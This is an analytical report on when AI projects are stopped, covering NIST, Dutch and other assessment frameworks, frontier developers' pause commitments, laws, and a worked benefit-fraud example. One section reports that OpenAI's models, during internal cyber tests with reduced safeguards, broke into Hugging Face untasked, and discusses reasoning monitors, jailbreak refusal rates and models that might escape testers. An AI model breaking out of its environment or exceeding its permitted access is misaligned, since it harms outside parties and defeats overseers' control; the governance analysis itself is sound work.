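The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a proposed system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about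 the results.

After Map, NIST writes, an organisation should know enough about the system's effects to make "an initial go/no-go decision" on designing, developing or deploying it. Because this includes whether to design the system, the decision can come earlier than the Pentagon's first review of an autonomous weapon, when developers already have a design. The organisation decides again under Manage, once it has test results. NIST also recommends pausing work whenever the risk becomes unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, "until risks can be sufficiently managed".

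Map has 18 items for the organisation to consider. They include the system's purpose, the laws that apply to it, its expected benefits, its financial and other costs, and the likelihood and size of each effect on people. One item covers "construct validation", or checking that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. For this item, the city with the benefit-fraud score would have to explain why its files of proven cases are a fair record of fraud. NIST also wants a baseline for comparison when a system replaces human work, but admits that this is hard to standardise.

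The organisation's executives are responsible for decisions about risk. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own "risk tolerance", the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its goals, within existing laws and sector rules.

NIST's online playbook gives more definite grounds for stopping. *Map*, its chapter on the Map function, suggests setting a maximum risk above which the organisation will not deploy a system, or will retire it early. It also suggests looking for alternatives without AI, including mostly manual methods. The organisation may consider a no-go just because the risks are too hard to map. Whoever decides can listen to stakeholders but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. NIST's *Manage* adds that AI may be the wrong solution to a business problem.

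The further reading in both chapters includes the abstract by Barocas and colleagues for their 2020 conference session on when not to design, build or deploy. Within about three years of the session, a government agency was recommending the abstract to people who manage AI.

The NIST framework is not binding. NIST tells readers of the playbook to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them, so a company could adopt the guidance on testing, skip the go/no-go decision and still truthfully say that it uses the framework. A no-go decision is binding only if the organisation has decided that it will be. When an organisation adopts the whole framework, the framework reaches level 3 on the four-level scale, because it sets decision points, makes executives responsible and allows a project to be stopped.

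According to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST was revising version 1.0 of the framework in mid-2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of these topics concerns the go/no-go decision, although the guidance on the Map function relies on diverse teams to notice bad assumptions.

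### The fraud score against a numerical limit

Suppose the city follows the playbook and, before anyone trains a model, sets a limit of at most two honest households delayed for every fraudster caught. The vendor promises that the software will flag 80% of fraudsters and 10% of honest applicants. Whether it meets the limit depends on how many of the 10,000 applicants are committing fraud.

| Applicants committing fraud | Fraudsters caught | Honest households delayed | Honest households delayed per fraudster caught |
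|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 12.4 |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 6.1 |
| 4% | 320 | 960 | 3.0 |
| 8% | 640 | 920 | 1.4 |

If *f* is the share of applicants committing fraud, the software wrongly delays 0.1(1 − *f*) of all applicants and correctly flags 0.8*f*. The limit requires 0.1(1 − *f*) to be no more than twice 0.8*f*, so *f* must be at least 0.1/1.7, or about 5.9%.

The city can estimate *f* without building anything. If random checks on 1,140 applicants find 23 fraudsters, the true share is probably between 1.2% and 2.8%. Even 2.8% is less than half of what the software would need, so the decision is no-go, and the city has paid only for investigators. The vendor also learns that, with 2% fraud, it would have to cut wrongful flags from 10% of honest applicants to about 3.3% to change the decision.

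If the city can't afford the checks, it is in the position NIST describes, where the risks are too hard to map. But NIST then says only that a no-go "may be considered", and a head of benefits who has promised savings may give that option little thought.

The head of benefits, who set the limit, could also change it after seeing the result. Raising it from two honest households per fraudster to seven would let the software pass at 2% fraud. The playbook's advice about vested interests suggests that someone else should set the limit, but the city may have nobody else with the authority.

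### The Dutch assessment

The Dutch government's assessment starts from why an organisation wants an algorithm. The first version dates from 2021. By 2024, more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made the assessment standard for their high- and medium-risk algorithms, according to slides from the Council of Europe (2024). *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* ("human rights and algorithms"), by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), contains the current form. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry, this time with the research firm Dialogic, as Dialogic's *Impact Assessment on Human Rights and Algorithms* explains. The new version follows Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems.

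Four to seven people fill in the form together, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues recommend two two-hour sessions and a one-hour session, with legal research in between, and warn teams not to leave the form until just before a delivery deadline.

The opening part is headed "Why?", and the team must finish it before turning to technical matters. The team writes down what problem led to the proposal and what the algorithm should achieve. It lists up to six public values that the algorithm might serve and up to six that it might harm. It also names the person with final responsibility and describes how the organisation would abandon the algorithm if it later decided to.

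Two legal questions in this part can end a project in the first session. If Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the system, the organisation may not use it. If the algorithm carries out a statutory task, the team must identify the legal basis for it. Only purely internal processes can go without one.

Part four deals with human rights. The team rates the expected infringement as light, medium or serious. The more serious it is, the surer the team must be that the algorithm will work and that no milder measure would do. The team then judges whether using the algorithm is reasonable, first given how well it is likely to work, and then given the alternatives, including doing without it. If either answer is no, the team must stop and go "back to the drawing board".

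This is stricter than anything in the NIST framework, but it has gaps. A team may skip both judgments if existing legislation or case law already settles whether the infringement is justified. It could then avoid looking closely at non-algorithmic alternatives, although the closing part includes a question about how necessary the algorithm is. The flowchart at the front of the form has only one endpoint, which a team reaches when the weighing of rights comes out positive. If it comes out negative, the team adds safeguards or tries alternatives and goes through the process again, with no limit on the number of repeats.

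The team only advises. An official or politician makes the final decision and must knowingly accept or reject any remaining risks. That person can overrule a negative recommendation but can't lawfully overrule a prohibition.

Benefit applicants may have little part in this. The English text of the first version, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment* (2022), includes lawyers, project leaders and experts in the field in all four parts, but citizen panels and interest groups in only one. The new form does include a question about how the people affected can have a say.

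Gerards and colleagues open the part on implementation with the surprising claim that unwanted effects always come from how people use an algorithm, never from the algorithm itself. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should reject an algorithm and not just a use of it. But before anyone used the city's score, it would already have been trained to miss whatever the investigators missed.

If the city were Dutch, the form could stop the fraud score at several points, each time on different evidence. With payroll data in the score, the AI Act's ban on predicting crime probably wouldn't apply, but the lawyer would still have to find a law that lets the city score applicants. A general duty to pay housing benefit might not be enough.

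If the lawyer finds a basis, and no more specific rule settles the matter, the team has to rate the harm. Some honest households could lose their homes if their benefit is delayed, so "serious" would be a fair rating. The team would then need to be almost certain that the software catches fraud, which it can't establish from the old files. It would also have to explain why matching incomes against payroll records isn't enough. An honest team would probably stop here, but one that wanted the software could continue by rating the harm "medium", on the grounds that investigators eventually clear the honest applicants.

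If one city recorded why it rejected a fraud score, the next city considering one could start from those reasons. A Government of the Netherlands (2024) report on pilots of the assessment found a strong need for a community where users could exchange knowledge, and recommended more coordination where, for example, municipalities use the same algorithms.

### The Situate AI Guidebook

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed *The Situate AI Guidebook* for American public agencies that have little more than a proposal for an AI system. They observed that public-sector AI in areas such as child welfare and criminal justice often fails because of early choices, including how an agency defines the problem. Agencies lacked a systematic process for deciding whether, and under what conditions, to proceed.

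The researchers worked with people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups. Agency leaders and AI developers took part, and so did community advocates and frontline workers, the staff who deal with the public. The method was co-design, in which the future users of a tool help to make it over several rounds instead of commenting on a finished version. It produced questions for discussion on four topics:

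- the goals and intended use of the proposed system
- societal and legal considerations
- constraints on data and modelling
- the agency's own governance.

For the fraud score, who takes part in the discussion may matter more than which topics it covers. A benefits investigator can tell a data scientist how patchy the old fraud files are. If they discuss the data before the city signs a contract, the city can drop the idea cheaply.

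The guidebook does much of what Wong and colleagues had recommended after finding that most AI ethics toolkits gave technical tasks to technical staff. They wanted toolkits to support non-technical work, help involve people without technical backgrounds, and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. But the guidebook doesn't give frontline workers any power over the result, so an agency could discuss every question thoughtfully and still buy software that its investigators think is useless.

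The three frameworks compare as follows.

| | NIST framework | Dutch assessment | Situate AI Guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the decision falls | After Map, and again after testing | After all five parts, with possible stops from the first | While the system is still a proposal |
| Information needed | Purpose, effects, costs, alternatives and the organisation's risk tolerance | Purpose, legal basis, data quality, effects on rights and alternatives | Goals, law and society, data and governance |
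| Who decides | Executives | An official or politician, on the team's advice | The agency, after discussion |
| Reasons to stop | Risk above the organisation's own limit, or too hard to map | A legal ban, no legal basis, or unjustified harm to rights | Whatever persuades the people in the discussion |
| Whether a refusal binds | Only if the organisation has decided so | The team's advice does not, but the law does | No |

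### An engineering standard, a review committee and an ethical test

In 2021 the IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns in design. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. A company that follows the standard studies where people will use a planned system, asks those affected which values are at stake, ranks the values and turns them into technical requirements. Its engineers must be able to trace each requirement back to a value.

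The standard uses value-based engineering, a method Spiekermann and Winkler described in a 2020 paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*. NIST lists the paper as reading on how to map a system's context. The method's proponents expect a company to be prepared to give up an investment on ethical grounds. But the standard is mainly a way to design a system, and it sets no minimum that a value has to reach. So the city could record "dignity" as a value, derive a requirement for politely worded letters from it, and proceed.

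China's trial measures for science and technology ethics review took effect in December 2023. They require organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including AI research, to set up a review committee of at least seven people, some from outside the organisation. Researchers need the committee's approval before they start. The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it, and each decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

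Some AI projects also need a second review by outside experts. These projects include systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 the industry ministry released a draft of more detailed AI rules for consultation.

The Chinese measures reach level 3 and fill the gap in the country's 2021 norms, which left researchers to review their own work. But the committee still usually belongs to the organisation that wants the research. The list of systems that need expert review, which would probably not include a benefit-fraud score, suggests that the state worries about public opinion at least as much as about individuals.

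*The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), from the Australian not-for-profit The Ethics Centre, states the question most plainly. It launched an AI version of design principles that the Centre first published in 2018. The central idea is "ought before can", meaning that an organisation should ask whether a system "should exist" before asking whether it is technically feasible or commercially viable. To pass, the system needs a legitimate purpose and ethical means, and its burdens must be fairly distributed.

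Asking about purpose first makes practical sense, because people who have spent a year proving that a system works rarely want to hear that it shouldn't exist. But feasibility and ethics are hard to separate. Whether it is fair to delay 980 honest households depends partly on how much fraud the software would catch, and a system that can't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. It seems better to ask about purpose at the start and again when there is evidence about performance, as NIST's two decisions allow.

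The Ethics Centre offers its eight principles to people deciding "whether and how to deploy AI" and states that they are not a compliance checklist. The launch article doesn't specify when in a project that decision should be made or who should make it. Based on that article, the framework is level 1, although it addresses whether to deploy AI more directly than the level 3 frameworks do.

### Grounds that can fail a project

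A project can fail a criterion only if some possible finding counts as a failure. Numerical limits, listed prohibitions and requirements for a legal basis all define such a finding. Many other items in these frameworks require a team to consider something, such as public values or alternatives without AI, and the team can meet that requirement by writing a paragraph.

Each of the stricter grounds has a weakness. A numerical limit ignores factors it doesn't measure, so the city's limit of two honest households per fraudster would reject the software even if each fraudster took enough to house a family for years. A prohibition leaves less room for argument, but it covers only what legislators thought of. A developer can sometimes avoid it by changing one input, as the city might by adding payroll data.

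The requirement for a legal basis works differently because it puts the burden on the people who want the system. A city that wants a fraud score must show that a law permits it, even if nobody thought to ban such scores. For public bodies this is probably the most useful ground for refusal, since it also covers systems nobody anticipated. It does little to restrain private companies, which don't normally need a statute to build a product, and a government with a majority can pass the missing law.

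Softer criteria are still useful because they cover harms that no list or number anticipates, and they leave a record that a journalist or a court can read later. A team can also turn one into a test by writing down in advance what finding would change its mind. For example, the city could commit to dropping the software if payroll matching catches at least half as many fraudsters with a tenth of the delays, instead of just promising to consider matching. The American Blueprint sets the same kind of test when it advises deploying a system only if it outperforms the existing procedure.

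When the city sets a limit matters as much as how strict the limit is. Setting it before the vendor's demonstration makes it a test. If the city waits until afterwards, it is likely to choose a limit that matches what the vendor achieved.

### Who wrote the frameworks, and for whom

The NIST framework includes a go/no-go decision, which counts against the explanations that principles leave it out because of industry involvement, consensus or a partly promotional task. NIST developed the framework with the private sector, through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts, and calls the process "consensus-driven". Congress had directed the agency to help organisations manage AI's risks and to promote trustworthy development and use.

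The participants may have influenced what the framework contains. It is voluntary, and each organisation makes the go/no-go decision by its own standard, so nobody has much reason to object. A fixed limit on wrongful fraud flags would have given many participants a reason. This fits what happened in the EU's expert group, where members objected to named red lines but accepted a clause that let developers judge trade-offs for themselves.

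NIST's framework probably includes a go/no-go decision partly because it starts from risk management. The standard responses to a risk, which NIST repeats, are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. Avoiding a risk can mean dropping the project, so people who start from risk management already have that option in front of them, while people who start from a list of values such as fairness and transparency have to think of it themselves.

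The Dutch form and the Situate AI Guidebook fit the idea that industry authorship matters, since academics with no AI product to protect led the work on both. They fit the mandate explanation equally well. The Dutch ministry commissioned a tool for deciding about algorithms, and Kawakami and colleagues designed the Guidebook to support decisions about whether to proceed. Because both authorship and task differ from those of typical AI principles documents, these cases can't show which matters more.

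The intended readers may also matter. An official in a Dutch ministry or an American child welfare agency regularly has to accept or reject proposals, and needs a way to decide. NIST writes for readers who can cancel their own projects, although it has no power to cancel them itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because Google's managers also had projects to reject, and the company's principles gave them no procedure for deciding.

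Believing that AI is coming anyway doesn't rule out asking whether a system should be built, either. The Ethics Centre ends its article by declaring that "the revolution is already here" and that the remaining choice is what to build with it, but it still wants organisations to ask whether each system should exist.

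## Stopping conditions in frontier developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published limits, and some have promised to stop work on a model that crosses one. Sixteen companies made the broadest such promise around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining which severe risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. According to a UK government press release, in the most extreme circumstances the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't bring the risks within their limits.

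*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, records a promise by companies not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below set limits. Few AI principles documents contain such a direct commitment. The document mentions no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But the companies set the limits themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", so a company could comply by setting a very high limit. The document also lists companies that joined later, with additions up to February 2025.

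### How a capability threshold works

Most of the frameworks express their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous levels of ability.

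OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model and compares the scores with levels it chose beforehand. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, because attackers may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people often get more out of a model after release than its makers did.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. The group uses "holistic judgment", so the scores alone don't determine its finding. The group then recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

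A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, staff must "halt further development" in all three areas, including training, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule bars release until the model's safeguards are good enough.

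This counts as level 3 on the four-level scale, because named people must decide at set points and may stop. But the decision comes later than in the American risk framework, where the first go/no-go decision can come before anyone has designed a system. A developer can't test a model until it has at least partly trained one. OpenAI can choose a checkpoint to test partway through training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but any earlier decision would have to rely on the forecasts alone.

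The framework also covers only catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Honest families could lose their homes because of the city's fraud score, but the harm would be far below that threshold, so a company that sold the software could apply its framework faithfully and never consider whether to build it.

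### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, and has since withdrawn it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than the safety procedures.

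Anthropic first qualified its promise with the word "implicitly", but later made it explicit. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another.

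The difference is clearest for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic plans to try ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. The industry column is much more demanding. A developer would need a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would also need an argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. A developer that couldn't make these arguments would presumably have to stop, but Anthropic writes of the measures in that column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

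Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out what would happen if it kept it. Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

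Anthropic has kept the stricter standard in part, through "competitor-contingent commitments" that aim to keep it in line with the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if its own protections were inadequate, even if it didn't know what its rivals were doing. Now the stricter standard doesn't bind it when it lacks that knowledge, which is most of the time, since developers keep much of their work secret.

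People who followed Anthropic disagree about how firm its old promise was. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI lab worthless.

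The second conclusion goes too far. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and a critic could draw that conclusion only because the earlier wording was clear enough to compare with the new. But the company agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks within its limits. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that makes the stricter limits depend on other companies, unless Anthropic also lets other companies' behaviour determine what it considers intolerable.

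### What happens if a rival carries on

OpenAI also has an exception for rivals, but it works in the opposite direction. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI is uncertain about a rival, it keeps its own safeguards in place.

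OpenAI added this clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and that experts were split over the update.

One reasonable argument for the exception is that an attacker needs only one model, so OpenAI's safeguards protect fewer people if a rival already offers the same help without safeguards. But two models are rarely equally capable, cheap and easy to get, and OpenAI would be the one judging whether they are close enough. On its own, the condition that OpenAI stay more protective would also allow a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival's safeguards blocked 50% of attacks and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still meet the condition. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that as well.

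Google DeepMind and Meta also have stopping conditions. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published the same month as the Seoul summit, set "critical capability levels". If a model came close to one before protections were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, which gives it a way to continue. In a 2025 revision, Google added that how far it follows the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections.

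Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a biological attack, and then identifies what a model would have to contribute to them. If a model reaches the "critical" level and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta will stop development. If a model is at the "high" level, Meta won't release it. Meta needs no separate clause about rivals, because a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, and it no longer would once a rival's model could do the same.

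| Framework | Stopping condition | What stops | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No general promise to pause alone: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Nothing that Anthropic has promised regardless of rivals | Stricter limits apply if Anthropic is confident that others keep them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At Critical, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections | Training and other development; release needs safeguards from High upwards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after confirming a rival's conduct |
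| Google DeepMind, 2024, revised 2025 | Put work "on hold" if protections aren't ready, or add other protocols | Deployment or development | Google's adherence may depend on what others adopt |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Stop development" at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk | Development; release already stops at the high level | A danger that rivals' models already create doesn't count |

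All four companies thus let their competitors affect their limits, although all four had made the Seoul commitment. Each has kept a way to avoid stopping alone, which supports the view that commercial incentives explain the limits. It is also consistent with a sincere belief that stopping alone would do no good, and the texts can't show which mattered more.

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI reached its own highest threshold in 2026. The episode started with the escape the company had revealed in July, in which its models broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

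OpenAI was then developing a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Two further posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), describe what the company did next. Some entries below concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its scores.

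| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in | Not yet assessed as possibly Critical | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other Astra tasks, on hold |
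| 28 August | Still under assessment | Restarted a large run after adding new security requirements |
| 1 September | Critical, with adequate safeguards for release | Still held back some smaller experimental runs |

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and take full control of an operating system.

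OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and added monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The monitoring raises the computing cost of the work it covers by roughly 20%. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

It is less clear that OpenAI did what its framework required. The halt applies to a model with Critical ability, and OpenAI gave Astra that rating only on 1 September, in the same post that judged its safeguards good enough for release. On that reading, the halt never took effect, because OpenAI had already met the condition for continuing when it assigned the rating. On a stricter reading, the halt would have started on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out. The framework does call for additional safeguards once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But OpenAI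 paused only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest of Astra's development.

The framework was also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after the August warning, it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By early December OpenAI didn't appear to have published a new version, though it had described its protections elsewhere, including in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and release.

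OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its stopping condition more closely than the wording. It delayed a valuable product and accepted large costs, which it might not have done without a published threshold. Yet the fullest pause came after the break-in and before the warning about Astra, so an accident may have slowed the company more than the threshold did.

The hardest judgment was whether the remaining risk was small enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that use tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. OpenAI has other defences, including software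 that detects misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities, so 83% isn't the chance of a successful attack, but it does show how much readers must trust the company's overall judgment.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and the company's first to be rated Critical. A second Critical-rated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

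The AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and considered the results consistent with OpenAI's rating for both models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported the results of its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

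The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and the network had a configuration error. Switching off the safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but the tests then confirm only that the models are dangerous without them. They can't show whether the safeguards work, and OpenAI's decision to release the models depended on those safeguards.

OpenAI's halt lasts only until the company has protections, so the clause can delay a model but has no provision for deciding that nobody should build it. In the Seoul commitments, the companies at least allowed for a model whose risks nobody can reduce.

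### What the frontier laws require

According to GovAI, developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two American laws require developers to have a framework, but not to stop at any particular level of capability.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report an incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would also have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical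 harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could give a company's own halt some legal force. But a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Developers can also leave a halt out of the document they prepare for regulators. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The document describes the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's halt, as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

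The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring developers to stop. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the model's most serious risks acceptable. Like the Seoul companies, the developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

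In the EU, a regulator, the European Commission, backs the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission could disagree with a developer that calls its own risks acceptable. But its strongest power is over the market, so it can more easily keep a model from European customers than stop a company from training it.

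### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Some American legislators want to take the decision away from developers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

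Developers have supplied part of the case for a ban. Anthropic says it can't keep to the strictest limits alone because its rivals might not, and a law would bind its American rivals at the same time. A law would also end the practice of letting companies test and rate the models they want to release and decide whether the safeguards are adequate, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra.

Capability thresholds also raise a problem of timing, because they take effect only after a developer has trained at least part of a model. That may be soon enough for a model that helps criminals, since the developer can keep it from the public, but too late for one that can escape. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a superintelligent system could defeat the people testing it, a rule that depends on test results would fail in the case where it matters most.

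The main difficulty is defining what to ban. Reason objects that the list of precursor traits would make existing AI illegal. Legislators could narrow the list, but a definition that covers only systems far beyond today's might not apply until a company had already built one.

A ban would also have drawbacks. Astra's ability to find software flaws helps people who fix them, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra found during testing to the software's maintainers. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, so supporters of a ban must either secure an international agreement or believe that racing is worse than falling behind.

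Both companies want governments to act, though neither text proposes this ban. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. This could amount to a power to refuse. OpenAI wants governments to help with "pacing the frontier" by changing incentives and making developers easier to monitor and coordinate. Both proposals would leave the companies in business, which is a reason to be cautious about them but not to dismiss them.

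In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to defend because it targets something developers choose to do, and because that practice might let AI improve faster than anyone could test it. Sanders has kept pressing for the broader ban, and called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech reported in Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

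Even the narrower ban would need a threshold, because developers already use AI in their research. Legislators could use the one in Anthropic's policy, which is AI progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. If automation tripled a company's speed on both measures, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed. Legislators would have to choose a number and find someone other than the developer to measure progress against it.

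## What stops AI projects in practice

Few AI projects come near a capability threshold. Organisations drop ordinary projects because the data are poor, the money runs out, a court objects or the public complains. How often each reason appears depends on where researchers look. Chappidi and Singh looked at a public database of AI controversies and a survey of people who work on AI systems.

They first reviewed about 160 academic, campaign and industry sources and sorted the reasons AI systems were not developed or were abandoned into six categories. For example, "development problems" includes missing data and inaccurate models, "organisational dynamics" includes changing priorities and weak support from managers, and "stakeholder feedback" covers objections from users, staff, experts or the public. One case can fall into several categories.

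### Public incidents and private projects

The database, the AIAAIC Repository, held 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" in its notes on how each organisation had responded, and found 143 matching entries. They removed 52, either because AI wasn't really involved or because nobody had abandoned the system. Of the remaining 91 cases, 85% ended after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage.

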